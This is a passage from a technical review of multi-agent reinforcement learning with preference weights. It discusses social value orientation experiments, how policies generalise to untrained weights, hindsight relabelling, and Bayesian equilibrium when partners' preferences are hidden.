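The uniform altruists had high total returns, but a small minority of agents collected most of the reward. Because every agent preferred others to have the apples, the agents specialised, with most doing the work that benefits the group and a few eating. Each agent kept its role even when the rest of its group changed. In mixed populations the rewards were more evenly spread, and the median agent collected more (27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup). McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations produce more general policies.

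The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Mixed and uniform populations share only one mean angle, 45°, where mixing made little difference. The gap in HarvestPatch was about 100, less than the standard deviation of 236 among the mixed populations, and both kinds failed at Cleanup. The best mixed populations had a mean of 75°, but there were no uniform populations at that angle, so their success may come from being strongly but not completely altruistic, rather than from mixing. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a higher median return only in HarvestPatch, and mainly when the mean was high.

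McKee and colleagues also measured generality by how well the median agent did within its own population, and no agent met a partner from outside it. But the experiment does show that different social preferences produce different behaviour. In one mixed population, the agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and set off to clean it while there were still apples to eat. Varied weights give an agent something to adapt to only if they make its partners behave differently.

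Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, came closer to isolating the effect of variety. They first trained four bots with fixed angles θ of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, ranging from slightly spiteful to strongly prosocial. Here θ sets linear weights, with cos θ on the bot's own reward and sin θ on its partner's. A new, selfish agent then trained with these bots, meeting a randomly chosen one in each episode. For comparison, another selfish agent trained for equally long with four selfish bots. Both learners had the same fixed weights, which therefore could not act as a cue, and only the partners' weights differed between the two cases.

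In a stag hunt, all four selfish bots learned to play safe, and the agent trained with them always played safe too. The agent trained with the varied bots tended to hunt with partners that hunted and play safe with those that did not. It also learned to adapt in chicken, where it pays to do the opposite of one's partner. Training with varied partners was therefore enough for the agent to learn to adapt, without redrawing its own weights. The agent could also get the information it needed about its partner, because its network had a memory and each episode allowed several rounds of play.

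In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method produced an agent that always defected. Each bot either cooperated or defected regardless of what its partner did, and defecting is the best response to both kinds of bot. Varying the weights produced bots that cooperated to different degrees but none that reciprocated, so the agent never had a reason to cooperate.

The benefit with new partners was small and inconsistent. On a scale where the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst 0, the agent trained with varied bots averaged 0.876 in the stag hunt, and the agent trained with selfish bots averaged 0.856. In chicken, the agent trained with varied bots scored lower, at 0.696 against 0.745, partly because most of the test partners tended to defect. Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why it also scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma, at 0.738 against 0.777.

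In Wolfpack, the fixed wolves kept their own weights while their partners' weights changed, and they did slightly better than the tunable wolves. Redrawing an agent's own weights makes it steerable, but these results give no evidence that it also makes the agent better with partners.

The effect of independence is harder to isolate, because none of these studies changes it while keeping variety and redrawing the same. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 study in which agents learn their own weights, has the nearest comparison. In one version each agent's vector is random, and in another all agents use the average of their sampled vectors. Averaging also reduces variety, because it pulls the vectors towards the middle. In addition, the program samples new vectors at every step, not once per episode, and the study measures the agents'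 success with the partners they trained with.

### When agents should share weights, or have matching ones

If all agents work for one user with one goal, they should share one preference vector. When the user changes it, it changes for the whole team, so the agents never have different vectors in deployment. With five vectors to draw from, independent sampling would give agents different vectors in 80% of episodes for two agents and 96% for three. Judging by the stag hunt, it could also make agents too cautious with their teammates.

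Agents on the same team may still benefit from different weights if the differences match their roles. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a small example. Two agents each choose a number. The team does best, with an expected return of −1.5, if agent A's choices average ½ and agent B's average −½. Each agent also has two rewards of its own, one for being near 1 and one for being near −1, and its preference vector weighs these two. Every pair of vectors leads to a single equilibrium:

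| Agent A's weights | Agent B's weights | Team return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | −1.500 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.563 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | −1.618 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | −1.618 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | −1.750 |

The best and worst rows contain the same two vectors and differ only in which agent gets which. If each agent's vector is drawn at random from these two, and the agents reach the equilibrium for the vectors they receive, the team averages −1.622 with independent draws and −1.618 with shared ones. Independent draws are as likely to assign the vectors the wrong way round as the right way round, so the extra diversity gains the team nothing on average. A theorem in the same study shows more generally that, for small learning steps, differences between the agents' weights help the team if each agent's weights lean towards the objectives to which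 it contributes most.

Giving agents different weights may add little even when the weights suit the situation. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, compares agents that learn individual weights with otherwise similar agents that do not. Each method trained for 5 million steps in each of four small coordination games. The main measure was hypervolume, which grows as a set of policies achieves better and more varied trade-offs between objectives. Learning individual weights that changed with the situation raised hypervolume by 1.6% in one game and by less than 1% in the other three. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

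Differences in weights can also improve one objective at the expense of another. The study with the two-number example includes a simulated crossing without traffic lights. Cars from the north and east start with weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west start with the reverse. When training also pushed the two groups' weights further apart, 23% of cars crashed and 1,192 an hour completed the crossing, compared with 32% and 1,674 for a standard method. These are averages over only three runs, and the crash rate varied considerably between them.

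At this crossing, the road a car comes from reveals its initial weights. Cars that use this accurate cue benefit as long as the assignment stays the same. Real populations probably contain many such correlations. For example, commuters on the same early train are likely to have similar views about time and money. The training method RUSP builds in such correlations by drawing some social preferences in groups.

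The stag hunt shows when such a correlation matters. Suppose an agent meets a partner of its own kind with probability c and a random partner otherwise. If half the population is team-minded, a team-minded agent has a team-minded partner with probability c + (1 − c)/2, which exceeds ¾ when c is above ½. At c = 0.8 the probability is 0.9, so always hunting earns an average of 3.6 if team-minded partners hunt. An agent that learned to play safe under independent sampling earns 3. Its own preferences are useful evidence about its partner, but it has learned to ignore that evidence.

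A designer who knows how correlated partners' weights will be in use can train with the same correlation, sharing one draw in a proportion c of episodes and drawing separately in the rest. Training then covers all 25 pairs, and the cue is exactly as reliable as it will be in use. If c is unknown or likely to change, letting the agents find out about their partners directly is safer. Whatever c is, team-minded agents that recognise one another do at least as well as agents that always hunt or always play safe.

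### An experiment to settle the question

To find out what independence contributes, researchers would need a game in which the best action depends on the partner, such as the stag hunt or a version of Wolfpack in which a lone hunter fails. They could then train otherwise identical agents under five schemes:

| Scheme | How agents get their weights | Pairs visited with five vectors |
|---|---|---|
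| Fixed pair | Each of two agents keeps one vector | 1 |
| Reshuffled population | Each agent keeps one vector, but meets a random partner in each episode | 25 |
| Shared draws | Both agents receive the same new vector in each episode | 5 |
| Mirrored draws | One agent receives a new vector and its partner the opposite one | 5 |
| Independent draws | Each agent receives its own new vector in each episode | 25 |

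The mirrored scheme visits as few pairs as shared sampling but reverses the false cue, so comparing the two separates the effect of the cue from that of the number of pairs. If the cue is what matters, team-minded agents trained with shared draws should hunt too often with partners that play safe, and those trained with mirrored draws should play safe too often with partners that hunt. If both groups perform poorly with unfamiliar pairs but don't make these opposite errors, lack of practice is the more likely cause. The reshuffled population tests whether agents need new weights in every episode or only new partners.

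Each scheme should have at least two versions, one in which agents can observe their partner before committing and one in which they cannot. A third version could give each agent's network the partner's weight vector as an input. Going by the stag hunt, drawing weights independently should remove the losses from wrongly hunting in all three versions, but agents should earn the full 3.5 only if they have some information about their partner.

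With the same total number of episodes, independent sampling gives each pair only a fifth of the practice that shared sampling does, and it could do worse on matched pairs for that reason alone. Running it for 400,000 episodes as well as for 80,000 would remove this handicap. The reshuffled population needs a similar check, because it divides the episodes among several networks.

The number of training runs matters too, because a stag hunt can end in either equilibrium. If a scheme leads to hunting in half of all runs, three runs will all end the same way a quarter of the time, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Ten runs will all end the same way only about once in 500 times. Madhushani and colleagues used three runs, as did the main comparisons in the study of coordinated preferences.

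Testing should cover all 25 pairs, with separate results for the five matched pairs and the 20 mixed ones. All agents should face the same set of partners, drawn from new runs of every scheme. Otherwise agents trained with shared draws would meet only partners trained that way, and a difference in score could come from the partners rather than the agents.

The main measure should be the loss relative to the best response. For an agent with weights w and a given partner, this is

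the best return possible with that partner − the return the agent earned,

with both counted by w. In the worked example, the agent trained with shared draws loses 0 with a hunter and 3 with a partner that plays safe, an average of 1.5. The agent that always plays safe loses 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, and the agent that recognises its partner loses nothing. Raw capture rates would not show this, because a high rate may simply mean that the partner was easy to work with.

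In a matrix game researchers can calculate the best response, but in a larger game they must estimate it by training a new agent against each frozen partner. These estimates can be too low. Madhushani and colleagues trained specialists directly on each test scenario as an approximate upper limit, yet in three of their four games the specialists averaged less than 1, so some other agent must have beaten them in at least one scenario. If a tested agent outperforms the specialist, its return should be used as the estimate instead.

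The experiment would take little compute in a small game. The study of coordinated preferences reports that a training run in its simplest two-agent game took 11.6 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten runs of each of the five schemes would take about ten hours, not counting the extra versions and the best-response training.

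## When does a policy fail at weights it was not trained on?

Even with a familiar partner, an agent can fail when a user gives it a preference vector it was not trained on. The Wolfpack wolves performed well with unseen preference vectors, but their five training weights lay close together on a single line. Other policies have been tested with wider gaps between training weights, more objectives, and training weights that leave out the ends of the range.

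### Between the training weights and beyond them

A policy interpolates when a new preference vector lies between its training vectors, and extrapolates otherwise. With two objectives, an agent trained with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the first objective interpolates at 0.6 and extrapolates at 0.9. With more objectives, "between" means inside the convex hull of the training vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *One Model for All* (2026), a study of language models that users steer with weights, argues that extrapolation cannot occur because every valid vector lies inside the hull. This is true if the training vectors include, for each objective, the vector that gives it all the weight.

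With many objectives, though, a vector can lie inside the hull and still be unlike anything in training. Suppose every training weight is a multiple of a quarter. Two objectives then allow five vectors, which cover the line as closely as the wolves' training weights did. Ten objectives allow 715 vectors, but each gives positive weight to at most four objectives, so an agent trained on all of them never has to balance five or more at once. If the weights are multiples of a tenth, there are 92,378 vectors, and only one gives positive weight to all ten objectives.

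Random draws leave the opposite gap, because they rarely include extreme weights when there are many objectives. If the program draws uniformly from all valid vectors with D objectives, a given weight exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^(D−1). With two objectives, one of the weights exceeds 0.9 in 20% of episodes. With ten, this happens about once in 100 million episodes, so a run of 80,000 would almost certainly never include it. A user's request to pursue almost only speed would then require extrapolation in practice, even though the vector is inside the hull. Policies with many separate reward weights, such as those in self-play driving, have to generalise across much larger gaps than the wolves did.

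Training on a wider range of weights can also make policies harder to steer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites a 2024 language-model study in which policies that read their weights from the prompt became easier to steer as the range of training weights narrowed.

### Gaps in the middle and missing ends

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MODULI*, directly compared interpolation and extrapolation. Their policies learned from recordings of simulated robots with conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use. They sorted the recordings by preference and removed 30%, either as three gaps in the middle or as 15% from each end. They then tested the policies on the missing preferences, measuring how far the returns were from the best that a separate network predicted. The table shows this deviation for their method, MODULI, and an older one, MORvS. A lower deviation is better.

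| Task | MODULI: gaps | MODULI: ends | MORvS: gaps | MORvS: ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 140 | 250 | 160 | 370 |
| HalfCheetah | 70 | 170 | 100 | 290 |
| Hopper | 220 | 2,420 | 1,100 | 1,370 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 10 | 16 | 39 |
| Walker2d | 150 | 280 | 650 | 1,450 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,280 | 2,380 | 1,600 | 2,240 |

In every task, removing the ends hurt both methods more than creating gaps did. This may be partly because a preference missing at the ends can be 15% away from the remaining data, while one missing from a gap is at most 5% away, since each gap covers 10% of the recordings. A fair comparison would match these distances.

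At weights it was not trained on, a simple imitation policy's returns fell to very low levels, whereas MODULI's basic planner tended to repeat the behaviour for the nearest preference in its training data. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a "slider", a second network that learns how behaviour changes with the weights and extrapolates that change beyond the data. This helps if the trend continues, but the slider cannot find an entirely different behaviour that becomes best at weights further from the data.

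Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used a newer method to train a policy on the same recordings, first on everything that remained and then on the best trajectories only. In all six tasks, the policy's hypervolume with missing ends was within 3% of its hypervolume with gaps. This does not establish that the method removed the difference, because hypervolume counts good trade-offs no matter which weights produced them.

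Yang and colleagues also measured how closely each return's direction matched the one set by its weights, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is a right angle. In the two-objective Hopper task with gaps, the second stage of training helped the policy find better trade-offs, raising hypervolume by about 3%. But the policy became worse at delivering the trade-off requested, and its alignment score fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

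### Where the best action switches

Interpolation relies on similar weights calling for similar behaviour. This assumption fails wherever an agent has to choose between two distinct actions. Consider an invented hunting game in which an agent puts weight w on a team capture and 1 − w on a lone capture. Hunting alone succeeds with probability 0.6. Hunting jointly succeeds with probability j, which depends on the partner. Joint hunting is better if

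j × w > 0.6 × (1 − w), which means w > 0.6 / (0.6 + j).

With a willing partner, j is 0.8 and the best action switches at w = 0.43. With an unwilling partner, j is 0.15 and it switches at w = 0.8. The agent should hunt alone below 0.43 and jointly above 0.8 with either partner. Between these values, it should hunt jointly with the willing partner and alone with the unwilling one.

Suppose the agent trained at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so that neither switching point is a training weight. Its behaviour between these weights depends on what the network interpolates. With a willing partner, hunting jointly is worth 0.8w and hunting alone is worth 0.6(1 − w), so both values are linear in w. A network that learned these values at 0.25 and 0.5 and interpolates linearly will switch at the correct weight, about 0.43. A network that outputs action probabilities has learned to hunt jointly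 with probability 0 at 0.25 and probability 1 at 0.5. If it interpolates those probabilities linearly, it hunts jointly 60% of the time at w = 0.4, where hunting alone is better. Longer games are harder for both kinds of network, because the agent's later choices also change with w and the values are no longer linear.

A mistake near the switch only slightly reduces the agent's return under its own weights. At w = 0.45 with a willing partner, joint hunting is worth 0.36 and hunting alone 0.33. But mistakenly hunting alone cuts the chance of a team capture from 80% to zero, which could matter a great deal to the partner. A measure based only on the agent's return would barely reflect this mistake.

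Averages over many partners can hide larger mistakes. Suppose half of all partners are willing and the agent has w = 0.6. The table compares three policies that hunt jointly at the same rate.

| Policy | Joint hunting with willing partners | Joint hunting with unwilling partners | Overall rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts correctly | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Ignores the partner | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.26 |
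| Adapts the wrong way round | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.17 |

A plot of joint hunting against w could therefore rise smoothly and pass through the correct average at 0.6 even if the agent did the wrong thing with every partner. To find such errors, researchers need to plot results separately for each kind of partner, using closely spaced weights around the expected switching points.

### High scores without control

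A policy can also respond poorly to weights well inside its training range. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found this in both Snake and their third game, a battle arena with teams of five. In the arena, the policy responded to the weights for gaining experience (rank correlation 0.74) and avoiding death (0.52), but hardly at all to the weight for destroying enemy towers (0.06).

Common measures miss this failure for different reasons. In the battle arena, an ordinary policy with no weights as input scored 1.33 on hypervolume, against 0.37 for the weight-conditioned one. Expected utility, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues computed it, scores each preference vector by the best of all the returns a policy produced. That return may have come in response to a different vector, so a policy that mixed up its weights could still get the maximum score.

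Differences in reward size may be one cause of poor control. In Snake, an agent loses 1 point for a collision and gains 0.1 for eating food and 0.01 for eating another snake's remains. With equal weights, one collision therefore cancels the reward from eating remains 100 times. Equal changes in the weights then change the agent's incentives by very unequal amounts, and most of the change in behaviour may occur in a small part of the weight range. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggested reward design as a possible explanation but did not test it.

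The results for Snake and the battle arena are harder to interpret because these are multi-agent games. Each test batch used one weight vector, so the weights of all the snakes changed together. A snake's return therefore depends on both its own response and its rivals' responses, and the correlation cannot separate the two. Tetris, where the policy responded well to all three weights, avoids this problem because it has only one player.

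The Tetris policy also handled a mid-game change in weights, which its training episodes did not contain. In a single illustrative game, the researchers moved all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through. The policy began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory.

### How relabelling narrows the range

An agent can fail to learn a preference even if the program drew it during training. Many agents, like the wolves, learn from a memory of past steps and the preference vectors used in them. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is wasteful, because each step teaches the agent about only one vector. They relabel stored steps with other vectors, in particular the one that matches the trade-off the agent achieved.

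Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that hindsight relabelling often lowers expected utility, which they calculated from the return that each weight vector actually produced. They tested four learning algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, usually with 16 training runs per condition. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, by up to four standard deviations, and raised it in one.

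A user asks a one-legged robot to balance speed against energy use, but early in training the robot falls over after a few steps. Relabelling treats the trade-off it reached in those steps as the one the user requested. After many such episodes, the network has learned mostly about the few trade-offs the robot happened to reach, whatever the user requested.

Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse and measure it as the share of preference vectors for which the policy earns less than 90% of what it would have earned without relabelling. This share averaged 69% in the 19 harmed combinations.

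The network fitted its training data well, but that data covered too few preferences. In 34 of the 36 combinations, its prediction errors were smaller with the relabelled vectors than with the original ones, so noisy data does not explain the collapse. A low training error is therefore no evidence that a policy will work at other weights.

The damage also has a threshold. In a two-objective version of the robot task, relabelling half of the stored steps did no harm, relabelling three-quarters cost about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them cost 3.5. Keeping some of the original vectors is enough to preserve coverage, which suggests a simple repair:

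new vector = 0.75 × requested vector + 0.25 × achieved vector.

With this mixture, the share of abandoned preferences fell from 69% to 6%, and performance recovered in 16 of the 19 combinations.

All of these tasks have a single agent. Partners could make relabelling riskier, because the achieved trade-off also depends on them. If a hunter with w = 0.9 meets an uncooperative partner and catches the prey alone, relabelling records the episode under a weight that favours lone captures. The network would then be trained to associate that weight with an outcome that the partner helped cause. These studies did not test this. The wolves in Wolfpack were not exposed to the problem, because their memories kept the original weights.

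### One network or several experts

When a single network serves every preference, its training updates may conflict. For example, an update that makes a robot faster may also make it waste energy. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that the updates for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36–53% of training steps. Adding up the weighted objectives at the start of the calculation reduced the size of the learning signal by 60–65%.

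Some of that reduction is correct. If an action gains 2 points on speed and loses 2 points on energy, an agent with equal weights should be indifferent to it, so the signal should be zero. When the program applies the weights would not matter if the rest of the calculation were linear. It is not linear, because the underlying algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far one update can change the policy. Ambadkar and colleagues apply that limit to each objective separately and then add the weighted results. They report that their single network outperformed ensembles of 200 networks on tasks with up to nine objectives.

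Their method also penalises the network if its behaviour does not change in proportion to the preference weights. This keeps the network from ignoring the weights, but it fits the hunting example poorly. With a willing partner, the best action changes abruptly at w = 0.43 and is the same for every w above that. The penalty would push the policy away from this abrupt change, so it needs to be weak enough for the rewards to override it.

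In *Cultivating Divergent Multi-Objective Expertise in Multiagent Systems via Expert Ensembles*, Thakar and Tumer (2026) instead divide each agent's network into four small expert networks and a router, which uses only the preference vector to decide how much each expert contributes to the action. They tested this design on a simulated four-legged ant, with two agents controlling two legs each. Over five training runs, it achieved 22% higher hypervolume on average than a standard network with the same number of parameters. They describe the results as preliminary.

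The two results are compatible because Thakar and Tumer blend experts within one policy, while the ensembles that Ambadkar and colleagues beat consist of separate policies. But hypervolume does not show whether either design gives users better control. The ant's two agents also share one reward and one preference vector, so the task does not test how they respond to a partner with different goals.

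Blending can also fail near a switching point. If one expert heads for the prey and another for a meeting place, the average of their movements may lead to neither. The router receives only the preference vector, so it cannot choose a different expert for a different partner. In the hunting example, the experts themselves would have to recognise the partner at weights between 0.43 and 0.8.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

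Some failures would remain even if the network learned perfectly, because they come from the weighted sum itself. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its returns on two objectives. A preference vector sets the slope of a line, and the policy with the highest weighted sum is the last point the line touches as it moves outwards. That point can lie where the trade-off curve bulges outwards, but never in a dent, whatever the slope. So no weights selected the policy with returns of (4, 4) when the alternatives were (10, 0) and (0, 10).

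Choosing between policies at random removes the dent in the expected returns. An agent that picks one of the two extreme policies with equal probability at the start of each episode has an expected return of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4). *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses the more general result that, in a finite environment, the expected returns of all randomised policies form a convex set, which has no dents. The random mixture doesn't help a user who needs at least 3 on both objectives in every episode, because each episode still returns 10 on one objective and 0 on the other.

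A weighted sum is hard to control even when the Pareto front is convex. On the straight edge between (10, 0) and (0, 10), raising the first weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the selected outcome from (0, 10) to (10, 0). At exactly 0.5 every mixture is equally good, so the weights don't identify which one the user wants, and no setting reliably produces an outcome in between.

Kubo and colleagues instead use a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation. The unsmoothed rule compares each return with an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and makes the largest result as small as possible. With ideal values of 10 and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for (10, 0), 3 for (4, 4) and 2.5 for the mixture (5, 5), so the mixture is best. With a first weight of 0.6, the best point on the edge is (6, 4), so the outcome changes gradually with the weights instead of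 jumping.

Kubo and colleagues prove that, under the smoothed rule, every preference vector has exactly one best outcome, which changes at a limited rate as the weights change, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proof covers small environments whose states can all be listed. Their method had the best average rank on hypervolume among recent methods across eight tasks with neural networks, but the guarantee does not extend to those networks.

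### From one agent to two

Most of this evidence comes from single-agent tasks. It applies directly if the partner's policy is fixed, because the agent can then treat the partner as part of the environment. The gaps in coverage, the conflicts between objectives and the limits of the weighted sum all remain. But each new partner changes the values of the agent's actions and its switching points, so a policy that interpolates perfectly with one partner may switch at the wrong weight with another. If the partner also reacts to the agent, a small change in the agent's behaviour may cause a large change in the outcome.

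None of these studies gave an agent new weights and then compared its behaviour with different partners. In the hunting game, researchers could do this by raising w in small steps from 0.4 to 0.85, once with willing partners and once with unwilling ones. An agent that adapts to its partners should switch to joint hunting near 0.43 with willing partners and near 0.8 with unwilling ones. An agent that has learned only the average of an even mix of partners would switch at about 0.56 in both runs.

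## How can a policy respond to preferences it cannot see?

An agent needs to know something about each partner's preferences to switch at the right weight, but a weight-conditioned policy normally receives only the agent's own. Firms face the same problem when they know their own costs but not their rivals'. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) shows how to analyse such situations, using a model that closely matches independent per-episode sampling.

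### Harsanyi's lottery

A firm's best price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs. It also depends on what it thinks the rival believes about the firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi replaced this endless sequence of beliefs with a lottery held before play begins. The lottery draws a "type" for each player, which determines that player's payoffs and information. Each player learns only its own type, but all players know the lottery's probabilities.

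With randomised preferences, an agent's type is its preference vector. The training program serves as the lottery, drawing w for the agent and w′ for its partner. Unlike Harsanyi's players, who know the probabilities from the start, the agents have to learn from many episodes how often each kind of partner turns up.

A strategy in such a game specifies what to do for every type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any agent can gain by changing its action alone, given the distribution of the other agents' types. *Meta-Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2026) sets out the model for games with finitely many types, such as Wolfpack with its five weight settings. For two agents with independent preference vectors, the condition on the agent's strategy σ is

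average over w′ of w·r(σ(w), σ′(w′)) ≥ average over w′ of w·r(a, σ′(w′)),

for every w and every action a, where σ′ is the partner's strategy.

The two commuters show what such an equilibrium looks like. Suppose each has a cost weight w, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a time weight of 1 − w. Let p be the probability that the partner takes a taxi. The taxi is then worth −10 − 10w(1 − p) on average and the train −30 + 25w, so the taxi is better if

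w < 20 / (35 − 10p).

If both commuters take a taxi whenever their cost weight is below a cut-off c, then p = c. The cut-off must satisfy c = 20 / (35 − 10c), whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.72. A commuter with a cost weight of 0.7 therefore takes the taxi without knowing anything about this particular partner, and averages −11.97, compared with −12.5 for the train. If it could see the partner's choice first, it would average −10.70.

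### What training rewards

Training with sampled partners favours the same kind of averaging. If the partner's policy is fixed, a policy that observes nothing about its partner does best by playing the best response to the average partner, which is the action with the highest average return over all the partners it might have.

The best response to a whole population can differ from the best response to a partner with average weights. A commuter with the average cost weight of 0.5 always takes the taxi, so an agent with a weight of 0.75 should also take the taxi against that partner. The same agent should take the train against the whole population, because only 72% of commuters take taxis.

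A policy with memory can also use its history h, which is everything it has observed in the episode so far. Its best action is the one that maximises

the sum over all w′ of P(w′ | h) × Q(a, h, w, w′).

P(w′ | h) is the probability that the partner has weights w′ given history h, and Q is the return from action a with that partner, measured with the agent's own weights. Trial and error favours parameters that lead to the same actions as calculating these quantities would, so the network does not have to calculate either one explicitly.

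In self-play the partner's policy changes too, so each agent's best response keeps changing. If learning settles where every type is playing a best response, the agents have reached a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Ordinary training does not guarantee that they will reach one, and the one they reach may be poor, such as everyone hunting hares.

### Updating a belief during an episode

Suppose half of all partners are cooperative and will hunt the stag, while the other half are selfish and will hunt the hare. Before the hunt, a cooperative partner moves towards the agent with probability 0.8 at each step and a selfish one with probability 0.3. After one approach, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner is cooperative as

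(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

This is just below 0.75, the probability at which hunting the stag becomes worthwhile. If the partner approaches a second time, the probability rises to 0.88, so the agent should hunt. If the partner moves away instead, it falls to 0.43. Each wolf in Wolfpack receives three frames, which show two of its partner's moves. That would be just enough in this example.

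The table shows how much the agent gains from watching longer, assuming that waiting costs nothing.

| Partner's moves watched | Approaches needed to justify hunting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | never enough evidence | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.42 |
| Partner's type known | – | 3.50 |

Watching a single move doesn't help the agent here, because no result would change its choice. Watching ten moves gives it most of the possible gain. If the game penalised every step, the agent would have to weigh this gain against the penalties for waiting.

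A trained policy reflects the mix of partners in its training. If only 20% of partners are cooperative in use, a partner that has approached twice is just 64% likely to be cooperative, and the agent should wait for a third approach before hunting. A policy trained with equal numbers of cooperative and uncooperative partners would still hunt after two. It would also misjudge cooperative partners from another training run if they tend to wait for others to come to them.

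### Must agents know each other's preferences?

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, make a much stronger claim about hidden preferences. They argue that agents can reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium only if they have direct access to everyone's preferences or a structured model of them. They present three theorems:

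1. If the agents' preference vectors are independent and uniformly distributed, and each agent knows only this about the others, the concept of Bayesian Nash equilibrium is "inapplicable".
2. If every agent sees the others' vectors before acting, an equilibrium exists.
3. If each agent's vector is a continuous function of its own private observation, an equilibrium exists.

The commute example contradicts the first theorem. In the example, the cost weights are independent, uniform and hidden, yet the equilibrium exists and takes only a few lines to calculate.

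The error is in the proof. Li and colleagues define an agent's expected utility as an average over its partners' possible types, and they correctly derive the distribution for that average. They then argue that the average doesn't exist because the partners' strategies are not measurable with respect to the agent's own type, which roughly means that the agent cannot work out what its partners will do from its own observation and weights. But the average can exist without the agent being able to do this, just as a gambler can calculate the average roll of a die without being able to predict the next roll. The average requires only that each partner's action be a measurable function of that partner's own type, and Li and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a strategy.

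The objection would also invalidate their other two theorems. In the second, agents see each other's weights but not each other's observations, and the proof averages over those hidden observations in the way that the first proof rules out. The third theorem even covers the case that the first excludes. If an agent's private observation includes its own randomly drawn weights, its weights are a continuous function of its observation and, by the theorem, an equilibrium exists.

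Milgrom and Weber proved a general existence theorem in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985). Besides standard conditions on actions and payoffs, it requires the joint distribution of types to be absolutely continuous with respect to the product of its marginals, as *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) explains. This means that any set of type combinations with probability zero under independent draws must also have probability zero in the game. Independent draws meet this condition automatically. Li and colleagues assume compact action sets and continuous, bounded rewards for their second theorem. Under those assumptions, Milgrom and Weber's theorem gives an equilibrium in the case that the first theorem rules out, so the conflict comes entirely from the extra measurability requirement.

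In other circumstances, an equilibrium may not exist. *Bayesian games with nested information* cites games with finitely many actions that lack even an approximate equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues describe another case, in which agents apply non-linear utility functions to their average payoffs. Hidden linear weights do not cause either problem. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, equilibria exist even when agents disagree about the probabilities of the types.

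In an equilibrium, each agent has correct beliefs about how each type of partner behaves. A learning agent still faces the difficulty behind the first theorem, because it has to acquire those beliefs while its partners are changing, and it may never succeed. This is a problem of learning, and the equilibrium concept remains applicable.

### A critic that sees every agent's weights

To address this learning problem, Li and colleagues' training method gives each agent two networks. The actor chooses actions using the agent's own observation and preferences. The critic estimates how good those actions are. It is needed only during training, so it can use information that the actor will not have afterwards.

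Their "agent-attention" critic works as follows:

1. For each agent, a layer turns its observation, action and preference vector into a list of 128 numbers.
2. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of agents, which sets how much agent j's numbers contribute to the estimate for agent i. Eight such calculations run in parallel.
3. An output layer for agent i estimates a separate return for each objective.
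4. The training program multiplies these estimates by agent i's weights, adds them up and adjusts the actor to increase the total.

The critic can therefore learn that a partner's energy use matters little in one situation and a lot in another. The actor never receives the partner's weights, so it learns which actions work well on average in the situations it can observe.

Li and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones in nine simulated tasks. In the "private" version, agents learn from only their own observations and preferences. In the "global" version, every actor also receives all the agents' preference vectors. The table shows the agents' weighted returns (higher is better), averaged over agents and ten training runs.

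| Task | Private | Global | Attention critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a fleeing target | 161.0 | 255.9 | 528.1 |
| Escort a moving target | 290.0 | 569.9 | 613.8 |
| Surround a fixed target | 225.7 | 436.1 | 615.7 |
| Carry a package together | −102.4 | −31.4 | −25.8 |
| Mislead an adversary | −160.8 | −64.5 | −26.9 |
| Reach a guarded landmark | −216.6 | −40.6 | −21.1 |
| Guide each other to landmarks | −109.1 | −67.7 | −51.1 |
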